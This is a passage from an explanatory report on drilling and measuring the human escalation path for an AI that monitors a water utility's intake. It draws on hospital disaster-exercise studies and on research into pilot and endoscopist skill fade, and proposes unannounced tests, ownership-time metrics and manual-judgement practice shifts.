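In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two simulated disasters, at least four months apart, with about 50 casualties in each. On average, they carried out 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second. The time they needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The study had only four pharmacies and no comparison group, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the exercise. However, three of the four wrote their first disaster plans because of the first exercise.

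*Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a German university hospital that spent eight months examining every process that depended on IT and creating paper substitutes where necessary, then rehearsed a 72-hour total IT outage. Participants gave the exercise an 85% rating for usefulness, but this reflects their opinion and doesn't measure performance. The eight months of preparation may have achieved as much as the exercise itself.

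Scheduled maintenance can also serve as a test. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. and issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency program. Nurses took an average of 8 minutes to confirm a prescription, and the whole process took almost 19 minutes. Staff had advance notice and the load was light. If confirmation took an average of eight minutes at the intake, where the whole wait is seven, most requests would miss the deadline.

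### Five tests for the intake

General disaster exercises rarely isolate the step at which a request gets stuck. These five tests do.

| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the main channel | Block the manager's app without warning | The manager accepts the request by landline or satellite in time for a three-minute check |
| Remove the first two people | The manager and the deputy secretly agree to ignore their pages | The shift worker or the software closes the intake on time, and neither reopens it |
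| Delay replies | Hold the manager's refusal for ten minutes | The software closes the intake at the deadline, discards the refusal and tells the manager |
| Flood the path | Send 200 alerts in ten minutes, with one closure request among them | The closure request appears first and somebody accepts it in time |
| Switch off the AI | Stop the model but leave its server running | The console shows the failure within five minutes, and the shift worker starts manual readings |

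Staff should not know when a test will happen, but every test message should be labelled as an exercise and should never include the words "This is not a drill", which the recording in Hawaiʻi did. The label does make the test easier, because the manager can reply without worrying about the river. Usually the software only simulates the closure, while a second worker watches the real sensors and can stop the test. Once a year the valve should actually close, because a simulation won't reveal that it has rusted open.

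The flood test has to use the real console and the number of alerts expected in a storm. Microsoft tested its gateway under load on less powerful hardware and with different traffic. The tests missed a defect that was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and it stayed in service for more than three months before it caused the outage.

Once the path passes each test separately, the utility should combine the tests. Guy's and St Thomas' could have passed a test that switched off one data centre at a time, but the heat disabled both. A storm at the intake can cut the manager's mobile signal, block the worker's road and increase the number of alerts within the same hour.

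### Three measures

The first measure is the share of alerts that reach an authorised person early enough to leave three minutes for a check. The denominator has to include every alert the software raised, even those that were lost in the network. The utility should also calculate the share separately for storms, because a good yearly average can hide poor results during storms, as it did for the availability of the intake's link.

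The second is the time to accepted ownership, measured from when the software raises an alert until a named person takes it on. An average can mislead because it leaves out alerts that nobody accepts. For example, if people accept 17 of 20 alerts after two minutes each and nobody accepts the other three, the average is still two minutes. It would be better to report that 85% of all alerts had an owner within two minutes and 15% never had one.

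The third is the share of fallbacks that a reviewer later judges right. The reviewer should see only the information available when the software acted, because knowing how the night ended makes the right choice look obvious. With the costs assumed earlier, closing the intake is worthwhile whenever the chance of contamination is above 29%. A sound rule can therefore produce many closures that turn out to be unnecessary, and the utility should not aim to find oil in the water every time. The reviewer also has to examine the nights when the software left the intake open, because a review of closures alone would find no errors in a system that never acted.

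Small samples limit what any of these checks can prove, and tests are much better for finding faults than for certifying reliability. If reviewers approve 8 of 10 fallbacks, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A path that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row (0.86²⁰). Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 consecutive successful tests, or 25 years of monthly testing.

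Each measure also needs a planned response. Dai and colleagues would expand an AI's autonomy only if each safety property has a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance, and someone clearly responsible for escalation. The utility could decide, for example, that if fewer than 90% of alerts arrive in time during storms, the head of operations must put an authorised person at the plant whenever forecasters issue a flood warning.

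### What drills leave out, and how skills fade

Drills can't reproduce all the pressures of a real emergency. A manager who is rested and knows that the valve won't move decides differently from one who is worried about a flooded home. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, warns that badly designed drills can even weaken a hospital's response, and recommends testing specific skills often, for example twice a year.

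Hospitals also find it hard to interrupt their work for practice. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a South Korean hospital that built a virtual copy of itself, with 317 clinical spaces, so that 60 staff could rehearse an outage with seven simulated patients. A virtual plant would let the utility rehearse a rare contamination repeatedly, but it wouldn't reveal a dead battery in the satellite messenger.

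Skills fade between drills, and judgement seems to fade faster than manual technique. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less help from automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, but many had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A shift worker at the intake may likewise remember how to close the valve by hand but struggle to judge whether a cloudy sample contains oil or mud.

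Some evidence suggests that AI has a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

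The escalation ladder makes the problem worse, because the people lower down get the least practice. If the AI sends one request a week and the manager answers 90% of them, about five a year go on to the deputy. If the deputy also answers 90%, only about one every two years goes on to the shift worker, who has to act when nobody else can be reached. Shift workers would therefore get almost all their practice from drills. If five of them took turns at a monthly drill, each would practise about twice a year.

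Workers also need to practise judging the river without the AI. On one shift a month, the console could hide the AI's assessments while the worker takes readings and writes down a decision each time. The AI would keep running and interrupt if it detected possible contamination or either upstream probe went above its limit, because a spill can pass between two manual readings. At the end of the shift, the worker and the manager would compare the written decisions with the hidden assessments and take a water sample wherever they still disagreed.
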